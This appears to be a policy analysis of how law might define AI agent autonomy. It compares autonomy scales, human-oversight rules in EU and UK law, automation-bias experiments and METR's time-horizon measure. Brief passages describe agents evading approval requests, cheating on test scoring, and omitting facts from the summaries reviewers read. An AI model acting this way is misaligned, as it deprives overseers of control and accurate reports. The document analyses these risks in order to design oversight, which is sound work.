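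Morris and colleagues also suggest that systems reach higher levels of autonomy as their capabilities advance. This need not conflict with Feng's view. Capability limits how much autonomy a developer can usefully give an agent, but the developer can always give it less.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. Its scale is adapted from SAE's levels of driving automation. At level 0, a system can do only what its principal (the person or group it works for) dictates. At level 1, it can do a single task by itself. At level 2, it can do a range of tasks by itself, but the principal must be ready to take over. At level 3, it does most tasks but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. A level 4 system does everything alone in certain circumstances, and a level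 5 system does everything alone without oversight.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as one of four dimensions of an AI agent. The others are efficacy (roughly, how much the agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. Goal complexity runs from agents that pursue a single goal directly to agents that generate their own goals. Generality runs from mastery of one task, such as a single game, to the full range of human cognitive tasks. Together, the four dimensions form an "agentic profile", which can show that a driverless taxi is highly autonomous but barely general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel drew up profiles for a Waymo taxi, AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools.

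A profile suits proposals like Aguirre's better than a single number does, because a legislator could set separate minimums for autonomy and generality. However, the two dimensions are not fully independent, because the autonomy levels refer to "a range" of tasks, "the majority" and "all". In a car, the tasks are parts of driving, but nobody has a complete list of tasks for an open-ended agent. An agent that can do more kinds of tasks on its own may score higher on both dimensions, so a law that required high scores on both could count the same property twice.

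### One coding agent, several levels

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a fault on a company's website. The agent finds the fault, plans the repair, edits the files, runs tests and publishes the new version. At first it needs approval for every edit and command. If the developer switches approvals off, it continues alone, asks for help only when stuck, and stops if told to. It often fails to detect when a problem is beyond its abilities.

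The OECD's scale, also included in Lassiter and Bent's survey, has four grades: the system only makes recommendations, acts after a person approves, acts unless a person stops it, or acts without human involvement. Mirsky's scale in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) runs from 0 to 5. An agent at level 4 has continuous full autonomy, but a human can override it.

| Scale | Approvals on | Approvals off | Deciding factor |
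|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 1 or 4 | 4 | What the user has to do |
| OECD | Low | Medium | Whether a person must approve or can only stop the agent |
| Morris and colleagues | 4 | 4 | The AI drives the work and the person gives feedback |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | 4 | 4 | What the agent can do alone |
| Mirsky | 2 | 2 | Whether the agent recognises its limits |

Several of these placements are open to argument, but the switch clearly matters on the OECD scale and makes no difference on Mirsky's. Real agents can also rank low on Mirsky's scale. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places the agents it studied at level 2, although they sent email, ran commands and managed files on their own. Agents that did all this without asking would be at level 4 or 5 on Feng's scale. Level 3 on Mirsky's scale requires an agent to recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to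 a person, which the agents in the study could not do reliably. A law that used Mirsky's levels as a threshold could therefore exempt an agent because it failed to recognise when to hand over control.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index that uses such a scale to measure how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The scale comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. Epoch called the list its "best first attempt".

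Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes how Anthropic uses the levels. At AL0, AI is not involved. At AL3, it "collaborates" and can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, work out what to do, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without a human.

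Anthropic rated the work by examining internal records, including Slack messages. It found that Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February and 26 per cent in August. AI collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the work, and Claude did not reach AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

The line between AL3 and AL4 is hard to apply. Sixty per cent of a task is both a "large portion" and "most" of it, so the level depends on whether the human gave close direction or only supervised. If more than 90 per cent of the work is at AL3 or above and 26 per cent is at AL4, then at least 64 per cent is at AL3, just below the line. A rater who moved one in ten of the AL3 items up a level would raise the AL4 share from 26 to about 32 per cent. Level 5 has a similar problem. Envisioning, a technology glossary, gives Epoch's wording for level 5 as "little or no human involvement", so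 a task with one brief human check might reach level 5 on Epoch's version but not on Anthropic's.

The main weakness is that Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The company has an interest in the result, and a model may misjudge how much a person contributed, especially if the person's thinking was never posted on Slack. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Still, people could hardly have rated everything by hand, since about 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August.

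A consistently generous rater would inflate the figures for both months, so this bias alone is unlikely to explain a rise from under 1 to 26 per cent. But a change in the rating model or the records between February and August could account for part of the rise. Using work records is still better than asking staff for their impressions. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions.

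Outside raters could check the index by rating a sample of the same records without seeing Claude's ratings. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed third-party evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. That access should make such a check possible.

The index rates pieces of work, so one model can be at AL3 on one task and AL4 on another. A regulator could use it to track how fast a company is automating its research, but it would not show that Claude itself is a level 4 system.

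### What a legal category needs

A researcher can use a scale with fuzzy boundaries to describe a trend, but a company that faces a ban or a fine will dispute them. A legal category therefore needs criteria that an inspector can observe. "Designed to operate without user involvement" refers to the developer's intentions, which are harder to check than the coding agent's approval setting and log. These show whether someone pressed "approve" before each command ran, but not whether that person really supervised the agent. Lassiter and Bent list a simple measure of this sort, the number of human interventions divided by the number of steps.

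The levels must also not overlap. With approvals on, the coding agent fits two of Feng's levels. It takes no action without approval, as at level 1, but it plans the whole repair and the user only approves it, which resembles level 4. Feng and colleagues would probably choose a low level, since they say an agent that must consult its user before each action has low autonomy. A company's lawyer would certainly choose a low level too. Drafters could remove the overlap by fixing the order of questions. An inspector might first ask whether the agent can take any consequential action without a person's approval, and consider who made the plan only if it can.

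Inspectors using the same scale should reach the same result, but percentages can overstate how well they agree. Suppose two inspectors each place 80 per cent of agents below the legal threshold. If they did so at random, they would still agree on 68 per cent of agents (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If the inspectors agreed on 75 per cent of agents, kappa would be (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.22. A regulator could test inspectors' agreement on a few dozen agents before giving a scale legal force.

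Finally, the law needs a rule for agents that change level during a task. Suppose the coding agent takes 50 actions to repair the website. The developer approves the first 40, then switches approvals off and leaves, and the agent publishes the new version without approval. The developer approved 80 per cent of the actions, but not publication, which mattered most to the public. A rule that used the highest level reached during the task, rather than the average, would catch this.

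Some scales instead rate an agent by its lowest level in any area. *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (2024) rates an agent as level 2 overall if it has level 3 abilities in experiments but only level 2 abilities in reasoning and forming hypotheses. This suits scientists who want to avoid overstating progress, but in a law that restricts autonomy, it would let a company lower an agent's level by requiring approval for one harmless kind of action.

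Any customer can turn approvals off, and in Anthropic's usage data, experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically more often than new ones. But a rule based on the highest level available, like Aguirre's definition, also has a drawback, because it would cover the coding agent even when the user approves each action individually. One solution is to make the vendor answer for the highest level the product offers and the customer for the level actually used. The vendor would have to submit the product for certification with approvals off, and the log would show which level the customer used.

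### The objection that autonomy has no levels

*Mind The Gap*, which compares legal definitions of agentic AI, treats autonomy as a change of architecture, "not a 'level' or a slider". An ordinary language model produces text once and stops, whereas an agent's scaffold runs the model's text as commands and feeds the results back until an end condition is met. On this view, a scale that separates a chatbot from an agent only by how much a human is present hides the engineering choices that create the risk.

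The paper warns that if regulators reserve the word "agentic" for systems at level 4 or 5, they create a safe harbour for level 3 agents, which already plan and carry out multi-step actions with tools.

The objection is strongest against scales that run from simple writing aids to full agents, such as Morris and colleagues' scale. It also gives inspectors two definite things to look for in the software, a loop and a list of tools. But a test for the loop alone would be very broad. Many ordinary chatbots now run one to search the web, so the test would group them with an agent that can delete a company's database.

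The best reply is that autonomy still varies once the loop exists. Feng's research agent has the same model, tools and computer at all five levels, and only the user's involvement changes. The paper's own definition also supports this view. It defines autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the execution of a command. A developer can require confirmation for all of an agent's thirty actions, for three of them or for none, so autonomy in this sense is a matter of degree. The warning about level 3 also relies on levels, and it is an argument for a lower cutoff.

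Agent architectures can differ by degree. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) ranks agents partly by how little of their code the developers wrote, which is relevant to the question of permissions.

A regulator could combine the two views by using architecture to decide which systems the rules cover and levels to decide which duties apply. The rules on agents would exclude a model that only produces text but cover the coding agent with approvals on or off, because it has the loop and the tools in both cases. The duties that apply to it would increase with the number and importance of the actions it can take without confirmation. Feng and colleagues argue that a level 4 agent that can earn money for itself after a single click of approval is about as risky as a level 5 agent that needs no click, which is a reason not to put too much weight on the last step of their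 scale.

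## What counts as human supervision

Most definitions of autonomy describe the absence of human direction, confirmation or intervention, so switching off a coding agent's approvals can raise its level of autonomy. An inspector applying such a definition has to look at what people do, which is practical because staffing and logs are easier to examine than the inside of a neural network. But a company can also change its agent's legal status by hiring someone to watch it, so the law must specify what that person has to do.

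### Approval, monitoring and later review

Suppose an online marketplace uses an agent to detect fraud and suspend sellers' accounts. An employee could approve each suspension before it takes effect, watch the agent suspend accounts by itself with the power to stop it, or review the suspensions a week later and reinstate any sellers the agent had wrongly suspended.

If the employee goes to lunch, the suspensions stop under prior approval but continue under live monitoring. Prior approval is therefore safer when people are absent, but it offers little protection if they approve everything out of habit.

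Reviewing suspensions afterwards comes too late for a seller who has already lost a week's income, but it is better at finding patterns. If 2 per cent of suspensions share the same mistake, a random sample of 100 has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Someone who approves suspensions one at a time may never notice that the mistakes are related.

Reed and colleagues define full autonomy as making decisions and carrying them out without human approval. By that definition, the marketplace's agent is fully autonomous when an employee only monitors it live or reviews its decisions later, however diligently.

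### "Solely" automated decisions in EU law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Article 22 may therefore not apply if a human takes part before the decision is made, but it still applies if human intervention is only available afterwards as a safeguard.

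Read literally, "solely" would let an organisation avoid the article by having an employee click a button. The EU's highest court narrowed this loophole in the SCHUFA case (CJEU, *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)*, 2023). A German woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score but not how it had weighted the data, and argued that its clients made the decisions.

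The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank generally could not.

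The same reasoning could apply to a marketplace that buys fraud scores from another firm and suspends nearly everyone with a high score. But the CJEU set no percentage for "strongly", and it did not examine how bank employees handled applications. A bank might follow a score 95 per cent of the time because its staff checked each case and usually agreed with the score.

Eight months earlier, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had looked more closely at what employees did. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed their cases. The court concluded that Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. In a parallel case, it ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain automated processes that affected its drivers, including their fraud scores.

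In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million over automated deactivations and inadequate information for drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions*, a notice from the French data protection authority, reports that the Dutch authority found no human intervention in suspensions for suspected fraud or in deactivations for low customer ratings. Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία* reports that Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations and considers the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers across Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber plans to appeal. Its spokesperson told Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that its policies include human reviews. A policy that requires review is weak evidence that anyone reviewed a particular driver's case, so the dispute may depend on Uber's records.

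### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Britain's version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour). Ministers can specify by regulation when involvement is or isn't meaningful.

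The Act uses a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if a human has no opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An officer who could have intervened but never opened the file would therefore count as human supervision, though probably not under the test for ordinary organisations.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, makes the ordinary test more specific in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The ICO expects the reviewer to assess the decision while it can still be changed, and to have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer should also understand the system's logic and limitations, and consider the data behind the decision. These criteria apply to every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough, and the organisation should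 record how the human was involved. Designing the system doesn't count as human involvement, because it happens long before the system decides anything about a particular person.

The ICO found that employers often failed this test when they used software to score job applicants. Its *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who sees each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. The manager has been trained to review everyone but studies the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked to reject them. Whether a decision counts as solely automated can therefore differ between candidates for the same job, even with the same manager.

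Most of the employers had described their software as decision support. This casts doubt on surveys that ask companies whether they supervise their AI. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites one in which 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and only 2 per cent reported no oversight. The manager in the recruitment example could honestly have said they checked the outputs.

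The consequences of failing the test have also changed. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards", which took effect in February 2026. An employer can now automate rejections if it informs candidates and lets them contest the result and obtain human intervention, though restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records. It therefore has less reason than under a ban to pretend that someone reviewed each application. A law that prohibited autonomous agents but allowed supervised ones would restore the incentive to pretend that a human is supervising.

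Data protection law also covers only part of what agents do. The British test applies to significant decisions about people, so it would cover an agent that suspends a seller but not one that deletes a company's source code. The ICO does not count an automatic refusal of a payment card as the system's own decision if a human chose in advance which cards to accept. That exception is sensible for a fixed rule but would be much too broad for an agent told to "suspend anyone who looks fraudulent", because the agent would have to decide what counts as fraudulent.

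The ICO has begun to consider agents directly, with a call for evidence that ran from 8 October to 20 November 2026. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO expects companies to choose deliberately how much autonomy an agent has and to set approval thresholds in proportion to the risk. A statutory code on AI and automated decisions will follow, but it is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. Courts will have to take the code into account.

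### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR concerns whether a human took part in a decision. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A highly autonomous system can meet this requirement, so compliance with Article 14 is a poor test of whether a system is a tool.

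Under the EU AI Act, the overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output and decide not to use it. They must also be able to override the output and stop the system safely. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the Act allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Article 26 requires the organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

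Article 14 also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But it only requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of this tendency, and someone can be aware of a bias and still succumb to it.

Technical standards will have to translate these duties into specifications. *AI Agents Under EU Law* identifies a draft standard, prEN 18229-1, that covers human oversight, logging and transparency. The paper also warns that reinforcement learning, which trains agents through rewards, could lead them to evade oversight. For instance, an agent rewarded only for finishing tasks might learn to choose actions that don't trigger an approval request, so an overseer who carefully reviews every request could still miss the most important actions.

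### Experiments on human reviewers

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better when the suggestion was wrong, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

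Training in AI does not remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI. Half of the doctors could consult error-free advice from a language model, and their diagnostic scores averaged 85 per cent. The others received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and averaged 73 per cent. The trial was small and used written cases, whereas a doctor treating a real patient could order another test or ask a colleague.

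Other evidence suggests that people's deference isn't always caused by the machine. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. People may defer to any advice that looks competent, so replacing the agent with a junior colleague would not necessarily make the supervisor more careful.

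A reviewer can also make good decisions worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI performed worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to do better when the human alone outperformed the AI. This matters for laws that rely on supervision, because users may be least able to correct an agent where it is most capable.

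These experiments mostly test advice on single cases where the researchers know the correct answer. Supervising an agent involves long sequences of actions, and an action that looks reasonable alone may be harmful in combination with earlier ones. The error rates above would not apply directly to this work, though there is little reason to expect supervisors to do better at it.

### Ben Green's objection

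In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, surveyed 41 policies that relied on human oversight. He argued that people are mostly unable to perform the functions these policies assign to them. He also argued that the policies make officials feel safe using faulty algorithms and shift blame from the agencies and developers responsible for an algorithm to the employees who operate it.

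Green would require an agency to justify why an algorithm is appropriate for a decision before using one, and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency would need approval through a democratic process.

One reply is that poor results come from poorly designed oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) argues that an overseer needs the power to affect the system, access to the relevant facts, self-control and fitting intentions. A tired employee with no authority lacks several of these, so that employee's failures are weak evidence of what a well-equipped overseer could do. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) proposes treating overseers as fallible and building checks on them into the system of oversight.

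These replies are compatible with much of Green's argument, since he too wants evidence that a particular arrangement works. They are less convincing for arrangements nobody has tested. A stronger objection is that if an agency removes an ineffective reviewer but keeps the algorithm, the people affected may lose even the occasional correction. Green answers that the agency might have to give up the algorithm, but a regulator would need clear legal power to make a company give up a commercial AI agent that saves it millions.

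His objection applies especially to a law that permits supervised agents and bans unsupervised ones, because the reviewer's presence then determines whether the agent is legal. If the reviewer catches almost nothing, the law has permitted an agent that is autonomous in practice.

### Measuring supervision

A regulator could ask for evidence on six aspects of supervision, most of which a company can record automatically.

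| Measure | What an inspector would check | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | How long each request stayed open before approval | An open window doesn't show that anyone read it |
| Override rate | Share of requests the reviewer refused or changed | Depends on how often the agent is wrong |
| Detection of inserted errors | Share of deliberately faulty requests the reviewer caught | Test errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
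| Information shown | Whether the screen contained the facts needed to find a mistake | Too much information can hide the important fact |
| Authority to refuse | What happened after past refusals | Staff may avoid refusals they expect managers to dislike |
| Agents per supervisor | Number of agents and requests each person handled | Ten quiet agents may need less attention than one busy agent |

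Time is the easiest to calculate. Suppose the marketplace's agent sends one employee 600 approval requests in an eight-hour shift. The employee has 48 seconds for each request, or 42 with an hour of breaks. At 240 words a minute, a person can read about 190 words in 48 seconds. Reading a seller's messages, checking the transactions and deciding whether the agent's accusation is fair will often take longer.

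However, the average doesn't show whether the employee spent more time on difficult requests. The employee could spend 20 seconds on each of 540 simple requests and five minutes on each of the other 60, and still finish in eight hours. An inspector would therefore need the time spent on each request and some measure of its difficulty. It would be a warning sign if difficult suspensions took no longer than routine ones.

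A low override rate alone does not show whether reviewers exercise their own judgment, although the rate looks like a direct measure of independence. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the ICO's position that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system's outputs and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed them.

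Let *e* be the share of the agent's requests that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong requests that the reviewer refuses, and *f* the share of sound requests that the reviewer refuses. The override rate is then *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*. Suppose the reviewer never refuses a sound request. If 6 of the 600 requests are wrong and the reviewer refuses all 6, the override rate is 1 per cent. If 60 are wrong and the reviewer refuses only 6, the override rate is still 1 per cent, but 54 sellers lose their accounts unfairly. A high rate is equally ambiguous, since a reviewer could produce one by refusing requests at random.

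Deliberately inserting errors separates these cases because the inspector knows which requests are wrong. Airport security already uses this method, projecting images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice. The marketplace could mix 30 unjustified suspensions into the day's requests and block them from taking effect if the employee approves them. An employee who caught 24 would have detected 80 per cent, but with so few tests the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63 to 90 per cent. Several weeks of results would narrow that range.

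The inserted errors should resemble the agent's real ones, including mistakes that only appear when someone reads several requests together. They should also be rare enough that the employee doesn't start looking for tests. No law sets a minimum detection rate, and a single rate is unlikely to suit every task. Missing one in five errors may be tolerable for unjustified refunds but probably isn't for unauthorised transfers of customer data.

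An employee may also miss errors because of what the screen shows. If the agent writes the summary that the employee reads, it can leave out a fact that would have changed the employee's decision. An inspector could give the original records to a second reviewer who hasn't seen the agent's recommendation, then compare that reviewer's decision with the employee's.

Authority is harder to measure because reviewers may have a formal right to refuse but be discouraged from using it. Data Protection Report describes the view that reviewers should feel confident they won't be penalised for overriding the system. Suppose approval takes one click but refusal requires a written explanation and a meeting with a manager. An employee with 48 seconds per request has a strong reason to approve, even if the job description allows refusal.

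The number of agents each person supervises determines how much time that person has to check each request. If each agent requests approval every ten minutes and a proper check takes two minutes, five agents take up all of a supervisor's time. In practice the limit is lower, because requests arrive in bursts and people need breaks. A company that wants to run twenty agents can hire more supervisors or let the agents request approval less often. Fewer requests may well improve supervision by giving supervisors time to examine the serious ones. But the agents would then take their other actions without approval, and a regulator would have to count those actions as autonomous.

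## Task length as a measure of autonomy

Approval records show how closely people supervise an agent, but not what it could do without them. METR, the nonprofit that criticised Anthropic's staff survey, measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can finish on its own by how long they take a skilled human. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it achieves a stated success rate. Because the result is a number of hours, a legislator could easily turn it into a threshold.

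### How METR calculates a time horizon

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures the length of a task by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do it as quickly as they can. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if two people finish in 4 and 9 hours, METR counts it as a 6-hour task. When METR has no reliable human times, it uses other sources, such as expert estimates.

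METR then gives the model a scaffold, adjusts the setup on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the agent six times on each task in a larger test set. The agent works until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or text. The tasks have clear success criteria that software can check.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This S-shaped curve runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. The probability that a model completes a task of length *t* is

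P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

where *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. The 80 per cent horizon is the length at which the same curve reaches 0.8.

Suppose *h* is 4 hours and β is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. The formula then simplifies to *h* / (*h* + *t*). The model completes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, 67 per cent of two-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 50 per cent horizon is therefore 4 hours and its 80 per cent horizon is 1 hour.

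A long task also has to be a single piece of work. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could do them in parallel. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex program, where each fix reveals a new problem.

### Difficulty and time spent alone

METR says that a time horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a 12-hour task in three hours. The payment agent described earlier could run unsupervised for a month, but if each invoice would take a clerk two minutes, that month of work would be evidence of a horizon of only two minutes.

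A time horizon also stays the same when supervision changes. Two identical agents have the same horizon even if one needs approval for every action and the other needs none. The measure therefore fits Aguirre's definition of strong autonomy, which depends on what a system can do without oversight, better than it fits British vehicle law or EU drone law. But it covers only the part of his definition about many-step tasks. A model can complete a 12-hour task in a sealed test environment without moving money or deleting anyone's files, so its horizon doesn't show whether its actions would be consequential.

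### The results so far

The first three rows of the table are from the results METR (2026) published in January. The others are from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data in October.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 0.5–1.8 h | – |
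| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 h | 2–8 h | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 h | 2.7–10.4 h | 49 min |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 h | 3.3–13.6 h | 66 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 h | 5.3–60.6 h | 70 min |

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20 per cent. Its January figures, published before the correction, imply that the 50 per cent horizon has doubled every 196 days on average since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure values above 16 hours.

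*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

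### How the numbers would fare in court

If a law applied to models with a 50 per cent horizon above 40 hours, a working week, neither a regulator nor Anthropic could prove whether it covered Claude Opus 4.6. The best estimate of the model's horizon is 12 hours, but the interval runs from 5.3 to 60.6. The outcome would therefore depend on who bore the burden of proof. The top of the interval is about 3.5 doublings above the bottom, so if horizons double every four months, where the law places that burden could change the date on which it starts to apply by around 14 months.

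METR acknowledges this uncertainty. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR researcher David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". An explainer for policymakers, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, recommends watching the slope of the trend more than any single value, and argues that it hardly matters whether a model's true horizon is 12 or 16 hours. That is good advice for planning, but a court would have to rule on one model, and if the threshold were 14 hours, the ruling would depend on which of those values was correct.

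The intervals are wide partly because METR had few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January suite would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those and used estimates for the other 26. A company's lawyer would ask who made the estimates and how often such estimates are wrong. On the older suite, *How to game the METR plot* found only 14 tasks in the most relevant range of lengths, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon significantly.

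Changing the tasks can also change a model's legal status. When METR revised its suite in January, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes with no change to the model. Under a three-hour threshold, the revision would have pushed GPT-5 over the limit. A legislature could specify one version of the suite, but the legal test would then keep that version's faults. In the January revision, METR removed 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because their instructions were confusing, their scoring was wrong or they were easy to cheat on.

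Cheating needs a separate rule, because an agent may pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. METR flags suspicious runs and has several people review them. Suppose an agent passes 10 of 20 sixteen-hour tasks, but cheats on 4 of the 10. With the same slope as in the earlier example, its 50 per cent horizon is 16 hours if the cheated runs count as successes, 9.6 hours if the evaluator discards them and 6.9 hours if they count as failures. A developer could fairly say that the agent never did the work on those four tasks. A regulator could reply that an agent that finds its own way around a test is the kind the law is meant to address. Drafters should choose the rule before either side knows which result it would prefer.

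The measured time horizon also depends on the test conditions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's 50 per cent horizon at about 15 to 40 minutes when it has to answer without first writing out its reasoning. The tasks were different from METR's, so the gap between this estimate and a working week isn't due only to the conditions. Still, a law would have to specify whether evaluators should use the developer's normal setup or the one that gets the best performance from the model.

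### Choosing a success rate

Claude Opus 4.6 has about twice the horizon of GPT-5.2 on METR's 50 per cent measure, but the two are almost equal on the 80 per cent measure, at 70 and 66 minutes. A regulator whose legal test used the 80 per cent measure would have seen very little progress between them.

The 80 per cent horizon is also not an independent estimate, because METR fits a curve with only two parameters to all the results. As METR (2026) explains, doing better on very hard tasks can flatten the curve and so lower a model's 80 per cent horizon. A developer could therefore improve a model and see it drop below a legal limit. The figure can also change a lot with the task suite. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes for that model on the old tasks. The figure on the new tasks is 49 minutes,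 although the 50 per cent horizon hardly changed.

Horizons at higher success rates are even harder to measure. METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short. In the earlier example, the 99 per cent horizon would be about two and a half minutes, and a few badly written tasks could distort the estimate.

An agent that succeeds at a task only 50 per cent of the time can still be dangerous, because a user can run it again. If attempts were independent, four of them would produce at least one success 94 per cent of the time, but they are not. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Repeated attempts would help only with the rest, and only if someone could recognise a successful one.

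The right success rate depends on the harm. An attacker who can try a hundred computer systems may need the agent to succeed only once, so even 50 per cent is a high threshold for a law about hacking. A manager deciding whether to stop checking an agent's work needs a rate far above 80 per cent. If a law is mainly about people handing over control to agents, a 50 per cent horizon will overstate how much work they can safely hand over.

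### Software tests and ordinary work

METR's main suite consists mostly of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has found that time horizons in other fields grow at similar rates but differ in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A legal threshold of "a time horizon of 40 hours" would therefore be incomplete without specifying the type of task. A software horizon is also weak evidence of generality, since a model could reach 40 hours in programming and fail at a short accounting task.

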